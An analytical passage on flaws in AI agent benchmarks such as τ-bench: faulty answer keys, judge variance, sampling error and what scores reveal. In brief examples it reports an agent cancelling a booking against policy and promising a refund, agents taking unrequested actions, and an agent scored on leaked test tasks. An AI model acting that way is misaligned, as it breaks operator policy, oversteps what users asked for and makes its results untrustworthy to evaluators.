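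In one false failure, a customer asked to cancel two flight reservations and wanted to know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The final database and all five expected tool calls were correct. But the answer key required the text "1628", a total that included reservations the customer wanted to cancel, so the agent failed.

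Vaghasiya and colleagues label the τ²-Bench part of their audit "Retail", but this task is clearly from the airline domain, since it involves flights. The 9.8% figure may therefore not be for retail alone.

Their example of a false pass is less clear. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without making the return. The database didn't change, which matched the answer key. If the policy allowed the return, both the key and the verdict were wrong, but otherwise the transfer may have been acceptable.

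Replacing fixed checks with a language-model judge doesn't prevent wrong verdicts. In 23 complete runs of LiveMCPBench with the same set-up, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Both the agent's behaviour and the judge's varied between runs, so the range isn't due to the judge alone. Zhang, Bai and colleagues isolated the judge's variation on MCP-Atlas by giving the judge the same answer to each task twice, at the setting where a model's output varies least. The judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks (14%). It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks.

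### How wrong verdicts affect a comparison

Let p be the share of runs in which an agent really succeeds, a the share of successful runs that the grader fails, and b the share of unsuccessful runs that it passes. Then:

measured score = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a is 10% and b is 5%. An agent that really succeeds 90% of the time gets a score of 81.5%, and one that succeeds 30% of the time gets 30.5%. The false failures mostly hurt the better agent, which has more successes to lose, while the false passes mostly help the weaker one. The difference between the two shrinks from 60 points to 51. In general:

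measured difference = true difference × (1 − a − b)

If a and b are the same for both agents and add up to less than 100%, the better agent still ranks first. But the rates can differ between agents. An agent that follows the policy strictly will fail more often on tasks where the key itself breaks the policy, while a more lenient agent may pass them, so faulty keys can reverse a ranking.

### Two audits of the same airline tasks

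*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) audited the 50 original airline tasks using runs by 13 agents, and found faults in 25. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a booking that didn't qualify. Eight had ambiguous instructions, such as a request to cancel a reservation without saying which one. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

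The researchers learned of Cuadron and colleagues' earlier audit of the same tasks only after finishing their own, so each audit is a check on the other. By their comparison, the earlier audit flagged 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Both teams flagged 20, and at least one flagged 29. The share of faulty tasks is therefore 40% if both teams must agree and 58% if one is enough. The teams disagreed on nine tasks, which shows that people who read a task closely can still differ on whether it is fair.

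Kirgis and colleagues also had two language models look for faulty tasks. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers considered faulty, plus 12 others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25, plus 9 others. This works well as a first step before human review, but removing every flagged task would also discard many good ones.

The researchers designed this audit to find false failures. They started with tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse, then instructed the language models to skip any run that had passed. The audit could therefore easily miss tasks that pass wrong runs, and the 23 airline tasks that reward an empty run in the *Veritas* test are mostly a separate problem.

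### What happens to the scores

Mishra and colleagues recalculated GPT-4o's airline scores without the tasks they considered faulty. They ran each task five times, and the number of remaining tasks can be calculated from their percentages.

| Tasks included | Number of tasks | Success rate | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 42.4% | 20.0% |
| Without faulty keys | 34 | 55.3% | 29.4% |
| Without faulty keys or user instructions | 31 | 60.0% | 32.3% |

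The agent's success rate rose by almost 18 points, although the agent and its runs stayed the same. In the shop, the same steps raised it only from 60.5% to 63.8%, which fits Cuadron and colleagues' finding that incorrect keys were much less common there.

With five trials per task, pass^5 is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time. GPT-4o did this on ten tasks, and all ten remained after both steps. Its score rose from 20.0% to 32.3% only because the number of tasks fell from 50 to 31.

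On the 16 tasks with faulty keys, GPT-4o still passed 12 of 80 trials. Some of these were probably false passes, in which the agent broke the policy in the way the key required.

Kirgis and colleagues found an even larger effect on consistency. When they left out the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of their 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Some of this increase comes from how the team searched, because removing tasks that agents nearly always fail raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty. But the team checked each task by hand and gave a specific reason for every exclusion, so the search method alone doesn't explain the result.

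Leaving out tasks makes a benchmark smaller. Cuadron and colleagues instead corrected the keys and added detail to the vague instructions, then ran three models on both versions. The scores are averages over three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
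| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 ranked last of the three models on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones, so an airline that chose its agent by the original scores would have picked the wrong model. The three original scores are within six points of each other, so chance may have affected their order, but it can't explain why GPT-5 gained 34 points and Qwen only 9. The faults in the original tasks evidently lowered GPT-5's score much more than Qwen's.

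Part of the general increase may have come from the tasks becoming easier. A customer with more detailed instructions gives the agent clearer answers, which helps an agent that would otherwise have misunderstood the request. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from the correction of wrong verdicts.

### Repairs and leaked test examples

τ²-Bench appeared a year after τ-bench, but according to Cuadron and colleagues it still had the same problems in its shop and airline tasks. Sierra, which develops the benchmark, released τ³-bench in March 2026. The documentation for Sierra's *tau2-bench* software reports more than 75 task fixes, which correct expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten some of the grading. In its announcement, Sierra credits many of the fixes to Amazon's audit and others to users of the benchmark, including Anthropic.

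Scores from before and after these repairs aren't comparable, even if both are labelled τ²-bench. An agent that scored 60% on the old airline tasks may well be better than one that scored 70% on the new ones. The repairs also did not make the graders strict, since Zhang, Bai and colleagues found false passes in the repaired release when they tested it for *Veritas*.

Princeton University's public leaderboard for agents has one list for all 50 original tasks, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, and one for the 26 without known faults, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The highest success rate is 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the smaller one. The 13 agents on each list average 44% and 62%, respectively. Verdicts on the smaller set are fairer, but scores are less precise because each task counts for almost four percentage points.

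The same leaderboard also included an agent that had been shown how to handle some of the test tasks in advance. It was a "few-shot" agent, meaning its prompt included worked examples of similar tasks. In December 2025, Princeton removed this agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* page because the file with the examples contained tasks from the test itself. Correcting the answer keys could not have solved this problem, since the agent's score would be misleading even if every verdict were correct.

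### Do scripts and computed answers avoid these faults?

None of these audits covers the travel benchmarks, so there are no comparable error rates for them. But the way their graders work shows which faults are likely.

An agent that does nothing fails both TravelPlanner and COMPASS, because each requires a plan. TravelPlanner's script accepts any plan that meets the constraints, so it doesn't reject a valid plan for differing from a single answer key. Its reference plans should also rule out impossible requests.

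TravelPlanner can reject a good plan because of an unstated rule, such as the one against airport meals, or a mistake in reformatting the plan. It can also pass a bad plan, because the script checks only the constraints on its list. For example, a plan with a cheap but badly timed flight can get full marks.

A program computes COMPASS's ranking, so nobody has to find the best trip by hand and risk missing a cheaper one. COMPASS also accepts any plan near the top, which allows several good solutions. But the ranking depends on how the user's wishes are formalized. If the program treats a wish as a strict requirement when the user's message leaves it open, the answer key is wrong. Ties at the cut-off can also fail a plan that is as good for the user as one that passes.

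A verdict can also be wrong because what the simulated user says doesn't match the data used for scoring. COMPASS's simulated user disclosed requirements wrongly in 4% of its replies, which would affect about 16% of conversations if the mistakes occurred at random. An agent could then do exactly what the user said and still fail, because the scoring program ranks plans by the original requirements.

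An error in a script or a computed answer can affect far more tasks than an error in one task's key. An incorrect key in τ-bench affects a single task, while TravelPlanner's rule about airport meals applies to all 1,225 requests. Such an error is also harder to notice, because the failures it causes look like a general weakness of the agents. But fixing it takes only one change to the script, whereas Sierra had to make its repairs task by task.

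## What can be concluded from a score when a dimension is missing?

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passes 98% of the telecom tasks in τ²-Bench, about 75% of the airline tasks and 37% of the banking tasks that Sierra added in March 2026. In all three domains, the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes records with tools. One difference is that the banking agent has to find the rules before it can follow them. The telecom score alone would have given no reason to expect such a drop.

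### Where scores stand in late 2026

Telecom no longer separates strong models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reports 98.0% for GPT-5.5 and 92.8% for GPT-5.4. In the original test a year earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 49%. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists independent results of 99.1% for JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 and 98.8% for GLM-4.7-Flash. These percentages would fit three runs of each of the 114 tasks. If so, the two scores differ by a single trial.

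A model can be near the top in telecom and far from the top in other domains. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many developers' models, keeps testing them on the airline tasks. In the October results of its *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026), GLM-4.7-Flash passed 67.5% of the tasks, while the leader, Claude Fable 5, passed 79.9%.

The airline tasks still separate weak models from strong ones, but not strong ones from each other. GPT-5.1, now an old model, led on 20 November with 80.0%, and the top 60 of 141 entries were within about seven points of each other. OpenRouter sees room for improvement because the top models fail one task in five. But since dozens of models of different ages stop at nearly the same level, some of the remaining failures probably come from the test. For example, an agent that reports a saving of $23,552.50 fails because the checker looks for "23553".

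LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first of 23 models on the retail tasks, with 91.9%, but the list seems to leave out newer models. OpenAI now uses other tests. Neither its *GPT-5.6* (2026) nor its *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, includes a τ-bench score in its results tables. Both instead include AutomationBench, which tests workflows across simulated business software. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on it.

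The two newer tests, banking and phone calls, leave more room:

| Test | Highest score | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 99.1% | GLM-5.2 and JT-35B-Flash | Late 2026 |
| Shop | 91.9% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 |
| Airline | 80.0% | GPT-5.1 | November 2026 |
| Phone calls | 67% | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | April 2026 |
| Banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | December 2026 |

### Banking rules in 698 documents

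Sierra spread the banking policy over 698 documents about 21 product categories instead of putting it in the prompt. The documents contain about 195,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026). Some describe fees and interest rates, and others give internal procedures for disputes, card replacements and identity checks. The documents also mention tools missing from the agent's list, which it can use only after finding the right page.

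In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The agent has to find both policies and notice that they affect each other, which means the order of the steps matters. It then has to find several procedures in the documents, carry them out, and later refuse a claim that contradicts the policy. If the agent skips a step or gets the order wrong, the final database is wrong and the agent fails the task.

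In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks on its first try. Sierra later tested 11 newer model variants, which could choose between keyword search, search by meaning and a command line. GPT-5.5 did best with 37.4%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%, so the top score is still about 49 points below a perfect score. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* had already reported Qwen's score in August. Sierra and Artificial Analysis may use different settings, so the rise from 37% to 51% is only approximate.

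Consistency improved faster than the success rate. Pass^4, the share of tasks solved in all four trials, rose from 9.3% for GPT-5.2 to 20.6% for GPT-5.5. These percentages are consistent with 9 and 20 tasks out of 97. If all the tasks had been equally hard for GPT-5.5, its 37.4% success rate would have given a pass^4 of only 2% (0.374^4). GPT-5.5 evidently handles some kinds of request reliably and others hardly ever.

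The new need to search for information probably explains only part of the low scores. When Sierra gave agents the exact documents they needed, the best score was still only about 40%, so searching accounts for perhaps 15 of the 75 points that the best model lost in March. The tasks are also longer, averaging 9.5 tool calls, compared with the 3.2 that Singh and colleagues counted in τ²-Bench's reference solutions. In its announcement of τ³-bench, Sierra likewise concludes that finding information isn't the only bottleneck, since agents also have to understand it and act on it.

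The way agents searched still mattered. Weak agents searched once at the start, while strong ones searched again when the customer mentioned something new. GPT-5.5, the better model, averaged 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. In COMPASS, the better models searched more. The two results are compatible because a COMPASS agent has to compare many offers, while a banking agent needs a few particular documents.

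Some agents did everything the customer needed but failed because they took extra actions. For instance, an agent might replace a card and also file a fraud dispute that nobody asked for.

### The same tasks by phone

τ-voice changes fewer things at once. It takes 278 shop, airline and telecom tasks and keeps their tools, policies and grader, but the customer phones instead of typing. Sierra's *τ-voice* (2026) describes how the simulated caller works. GPT-4.1 writes what the caller says, and a speech program reads it out in one of several voices and accents. The simulator then adds background noise, compresses the sound as a phone line would and drops parts of it. Both sides can speak at the same time. Every two seconds, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt, give way or murmur something like "uh-huh".

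The *clean* version of the test uses a single voice, no noise and strict turns. The *realistic* version has all the complications.

| Agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 in text, with reasoning | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 in text, without reasoning | 54% |
| First voice agents tested, clean | 31–51% |
| First voice agents tested, realistic | 26–38% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, April 2026 | 67% |

The second row of the table suggests that much of the gap between text and voice scores comes from a lack of reasoning, although the summary of the *τ-Voice* paper (2026) attributes the gap largely to voice itself. GPT-5 in text scores 47 points higher than the best of the first voice agents in realistic conditions. GPT-4.1, also in text, scores 31 points lower than GPT-5, apparently because it doesn't reason before it answers. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways too, but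 the latest voice result supports it, since xAI's reasoning voice model raised the best score by 29 points in about two months.

Speech causes failures of its own. If an agent mishears one letter when a customer spells a name, it can't verify who is calling, and everything that follows fails. Annotators traced 79% to 90% of the failures they examined to the agent, so the simulation may have caused some of the rest. The test covers only English, with synthetic accents. The simulated caller also reads the agent's words instead of listening to them, so unclear speech wouldn't lower an agent's score.

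### One model on several tests

GPT-5.2 has results on enough of these benchmarks to show how much one model's scores can vary. The settings differ between benchmarks, including how long the model could reason.

| Test | GPT-5.2's success rate | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, airline and telecom, in text | About 85% | Following a policy in the prompt, with a simulated customer |
| Shop and airline, simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' study | Up to 77.8% | Much the same, on the older tasks |
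| Shop and airline, people as customers | 63.6% | The same tasks, with shorter and less complete messages |
| Airline, OpenRouter | 73.3% | Following complicated rules on refunds and changes |
| TRIP-Bench, loose | 45% | A feasible trip with few violations, while the user changes requests |
| TRIP-Bench, strict | 18.5% | The same trips with no violation at all |
| Banking | 25.5% | Finding the rules and carrying out long procedures |

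Some neighbouring rows differ in only one respect. Replacing simulated customers with people lowers the success rate by up to 14 points. Switching TRIP-Bench from loose to strict scoring, which can fail a plan over one restaurant, lowers it by 26.5 points for the same agent and plans. So GPT-5.2's scores of 18.5% on TRIP-Bench and 25.5% on banking don't mean that it is worse at planning trips.

The drop in scores from the airline tasks to the banking tasks is harder to explain because the banking tasks add documents, hidden tools and longer procedures at once. A benchmark's builders can separate these causes by removing one at a time, as Sierra did when it supplied the documents.

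### Do the benchmarks rank models alike?

If every benchmark measured the same general ability, models would rank in roughly the same order on all of them. Testing this properly would require running the same models with the same settings on every benchmark. The published scores are far less complete, but they allow two comparisons.

For the first, the COMPASS column gives the share of tasks in which the agent's plan was in the top 5%, and the airline column is from OpenRouter's October results.

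| Model | COMPASS | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18% | 43.1% |

The order is almost the same on both tests (rank correlation 0.9, where 1 means identical order), although one is about finding cheap trips and the other is about following an airline's rules.

For the second comparison, the AutomationBench scores are the ones OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, and all five models date from 2026.

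| Model | AutomationBench | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 68.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 74.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% | 79.9% |

The correlation here is −0.6 because the top model on each test is last on the other. With five models, a correlation at least this far from zero occurs by chance about a third of the time, so it isn't evidence that the two tests conflict. It does show that an airline score is a poor guide to the order of the best models.

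GPT-6 Astra may have come last because of its settings. OpenAI reports each model's best result across effort levels. On OpenRouter, Astra produced about 3,700 tokens per airline task, while GPT-5.1 produced 36,500 and scored 77.1%. Astra Pro produced 12,400 and scored 72.7%.

Model rankings can also reverse between benchmarks because the graders penalise different things. GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on COMPASS but worse on WildToolBench, probably because its extra searches helped in the first test and counted as errors in the second.

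Over a wide range of models, the results look as if the benchmarks measured one broad ability, since a much stronger model tends to score higher on all of them. Among the best models, the order changes from test to test. That could mean that the dimensions are separate abilities, but differences in settings, scoring and luck would have the same effect. Training experiments are also inconclusive. EnvFactory's models improved on τ²-Bench and VitaBench after training outside those benchmarks, while Wu and colleagues' travel model got worse at answering questions as it got better at TravelPlanner.

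Almost any of these benchmarks can rule out weak models, but choosing between two strong ones requires a test that resembles the job the agent will do.

### Why two scores may not be comparable

GPT-5.1 has at least three published scores on τ²-Bench's airline tasks. Wizwand's *Agentic Tasks on Tau2 Airline*, a collection of published results, lists 64% in January 2026. OpenRouter listed 77.1% in October and 80.0% in November.

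Much of the gap may come from different versions of the tasks, since GPT-5 gained 34 points when Cuadron and colleagues corrected them. OpenRouter labels its data "verified", which suggests the corrected tasks, while Wizwand gives no version. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* ranks scores for "τ³-Telecom", "τ²-Bench Retail" and plain "τ-bench" together, so the ranking has no clear meaning.

The simulator can affect a score as much as the tasks do. According to Wizwand's *Agentic Task on tau2 Telecom*, HyperCLOVA X 32B Think scored 65.1% when GPT-4.1 played the customer and 92.3% when GPT-5.1 did. GPT-5.1's own score as the agent hardly changed, from 80.9% to 81.2%, so HyperCLOVA went from 16 points behind it to 11 points ahead. In telecom, the customer operates the phone, so a more capable simulator may need less guidance to repair the faults, which would help a weaker agent more. On the airline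 tasks, Wizwand lists the same scores with both simulators, 64% for GPT-5.1 and 58% for HyperCLOVA. This fits the explanation, but the scores could also be identical because the same runs were listed twice.

The step limit was 30 in the original τ-bench runs and is 200 at OpenRouter. The higher limit gives a thorough agent time to finish but doesn't help one that is stuck. In one of OpenRouter's examples, GPT-4o mini retried the same faulty payment dozens of times until it reached the limit, which counts as a failure.

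Developers may also change the prompt. OpenAI reports GPT-5.5's telecom scores with the original prompts and leaves out other companies' results because they used adjusted prompts. Wording can affect scores even when the meaning stays the same. *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, part of Princeton's leaderboard, rates how well agents keep their accuracy when the prompt is reworded. Several score between 0.84 and 0.98, where 1 apparently means no loss. If the rating is the share of accuracy that remains, an agent with 59% accuracy and a rating of 0.84 would fall to about 50%. Another agent has 44.6% accuracy but a rating of 0.98, so higher accuracy doesn't guarantee more robustness.

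The company that runs a model can affect its score. In OpenRouter's October results, GLM 5.3 Flash scored 75.6% with the default choice of provider and 70.0% at DigitalOcean, where it also produced a third as many tokens.

### How large is the sampling error?

Two scores from identical set-ups can still differ by chance. With one trial for each of n tasks and a success rate of p, the 95% margin is approximately

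margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For two agents tested on separate samples, the margin for the difference between their scores is √2 times as large. At a success rate of 60%, that gives:

| Number of tasks | Example | Margin for one score | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Airline | ±14 points | ±19 points |
| 97 | Banking | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 114 | Telecom | ±9 points | ±13 points |
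| 281 | COMPASS | ±6 points | ±8 points |

The top three models in banking are less than one point apart, so their order means nothing.

Repeating the trials helps less than one might think. Part of the variation comes from the agent's randomness on each task, and more trials average that out. The rest comes from the choice of tasks, since another 50 airline tasks might be easier or harder. Let W be the first part and B the second, so that W + B = p × (1 − p). With m trials per task:

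margin = 1.96 × √((B + W / m) / n)

If differences between tasks and differences between runs on the same task contribute equally to the variance, then on 50 tasks at a 60% score, running each task four times instead of once reduces the margin of error from ±14 to ±11 points. Getting it below about ±10 would require more tasks, however many trials are run. OpenRouter reports standard deviations of around two points for many models, but these measure how much the score varies between runs on the same tasks, not how well an agent would do on other airline requests.

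Comparing two agents task by task is more precise because both face the same easy and hard tasks. Suppose their results differ on only 10 of 50 tasks, and the first agent passes 8 of those while the second passes the other 2, so the first leads by 12 points. The margin for that difference is ±12 instead of ±19, so the lead is borderline instead of negligible. This calculation requires the result for every task, but most leaderboards show only the average.

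### What each missing dimension leaves open

When a test doesn't require an ability, a high score is no evidence that the agent has it. A low score also has fewer possible causes, because lacking that ability can't be one of them.

| Not tested | Example | What a high score fails to show | What a low score may be due to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator policy | COMPASS, TravelPlanner | That the agent refuses what the operator forbids | Missed user constraints, too little searching or an unstated rule in the checker |
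| Finding the best option | τ-bench, TRIP-Bench | That the agent finds the cheapest of many acceptable options | One wrong detail or broken rule, even if the agent is good at comparing prices |
| Long chains of dependent tools | UserBench | That the agent can carry out a complicated booking or repair | Failure to find out what the user wants |
| Finding rules in documents | Shop, airline and telecom | That the agent would find a rule that isn't in its prompt | Misapplying rules it already has |
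| Requests that change or disappear | TravelPlanner, COMPASS | That the agent keeps track of the current request | A planning problem that is hard even with every requirement known |
| A user who has to act | COMPASS, shop, airline | That the agent can guide a customer through a repair | The agent's own use of tools, or poor questions |
| Speech | Every text benchmark | That the agent understands a name on a noisy line | Reasoning, rules or tools, but not hearing |
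| Real customers | Every benchmark with a user simulator | That the agent copes with terse or mistaken messages | A simulator that leaves out part of its instructions |
| New tasks | Any fixed, public set | That the agent can do more than it has practised | Faulty answer keys, which count against it in every run |

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds by chat, and a candidate scores 92% on τ²-Bench's shop tasks. The score is good evidence that the agent can identify an order, collect the details and make the right change. It is weak evidence that the agent will refuse refunds it shouldn't give, because the benchmark's tools block many forbidden actions and its simulated customers rarely insist. The airline tasks are closer to the shop's problem because the agent itself has to decide who gets a refund. But an agent that refuses everyone would do well on the tasks that call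 for a refusal, so the shop should separately check the results on tasks where the customer is entitled to a refund.

If the shop keeps its rules in a help centre with hundreds of pages, a banking score is more informative than either. When the agent does badly with those pages, the shop can rerun the same cases with the right pages in the prompt. The shop needs better search if the agent now succeeds, but better search won't help if it still fails.

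The shop's own test should include pairs of customers, one entitled to a refund and one who isn't but keeps pressing for it. About 140 cases give a margin of ±5 points at a 90% success rate. Someone also has to read the transcripts, because the final database won't show whether the agent checked the customer's identity. Each case needs more than one trial because the same agent can act differently each time. In an OpenRouter example, GPT-4o mini cancelled a booking against policy and promised a $208 refund in one run, but refused in another run of the same task.

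A travel agency wants an agent that suggests trips, which its staff then book. Telecom and banking scores matter little for this agent. COMPASS is the best guide to whether customers will get a cheap trip rather than just an acceptable one, but its simulated users never withdraw a request. TRIP-Bench includes withdrawn requests, and its loose score is more relevant because staff can correct small mistakes before they book. If the agent booked trips on its own, the strict score would matter more.

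If the candidate does badly on TRIP-Bench, the trips may be too hard for it, or it may be unable to cope with customers who change their minds. Giving it each final list of requirements in a single message would help to show which, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.2. If the candidate still fails, a program that checks opening hours and travel times may help more than practice in conversation.

If the agency later lets the agent cancel trips, the agency will also need the refund agent's tests, because neither COMPASS nor TRIP-Bench would reveal an agent that gives refunds to customers who aren't entitled to them.
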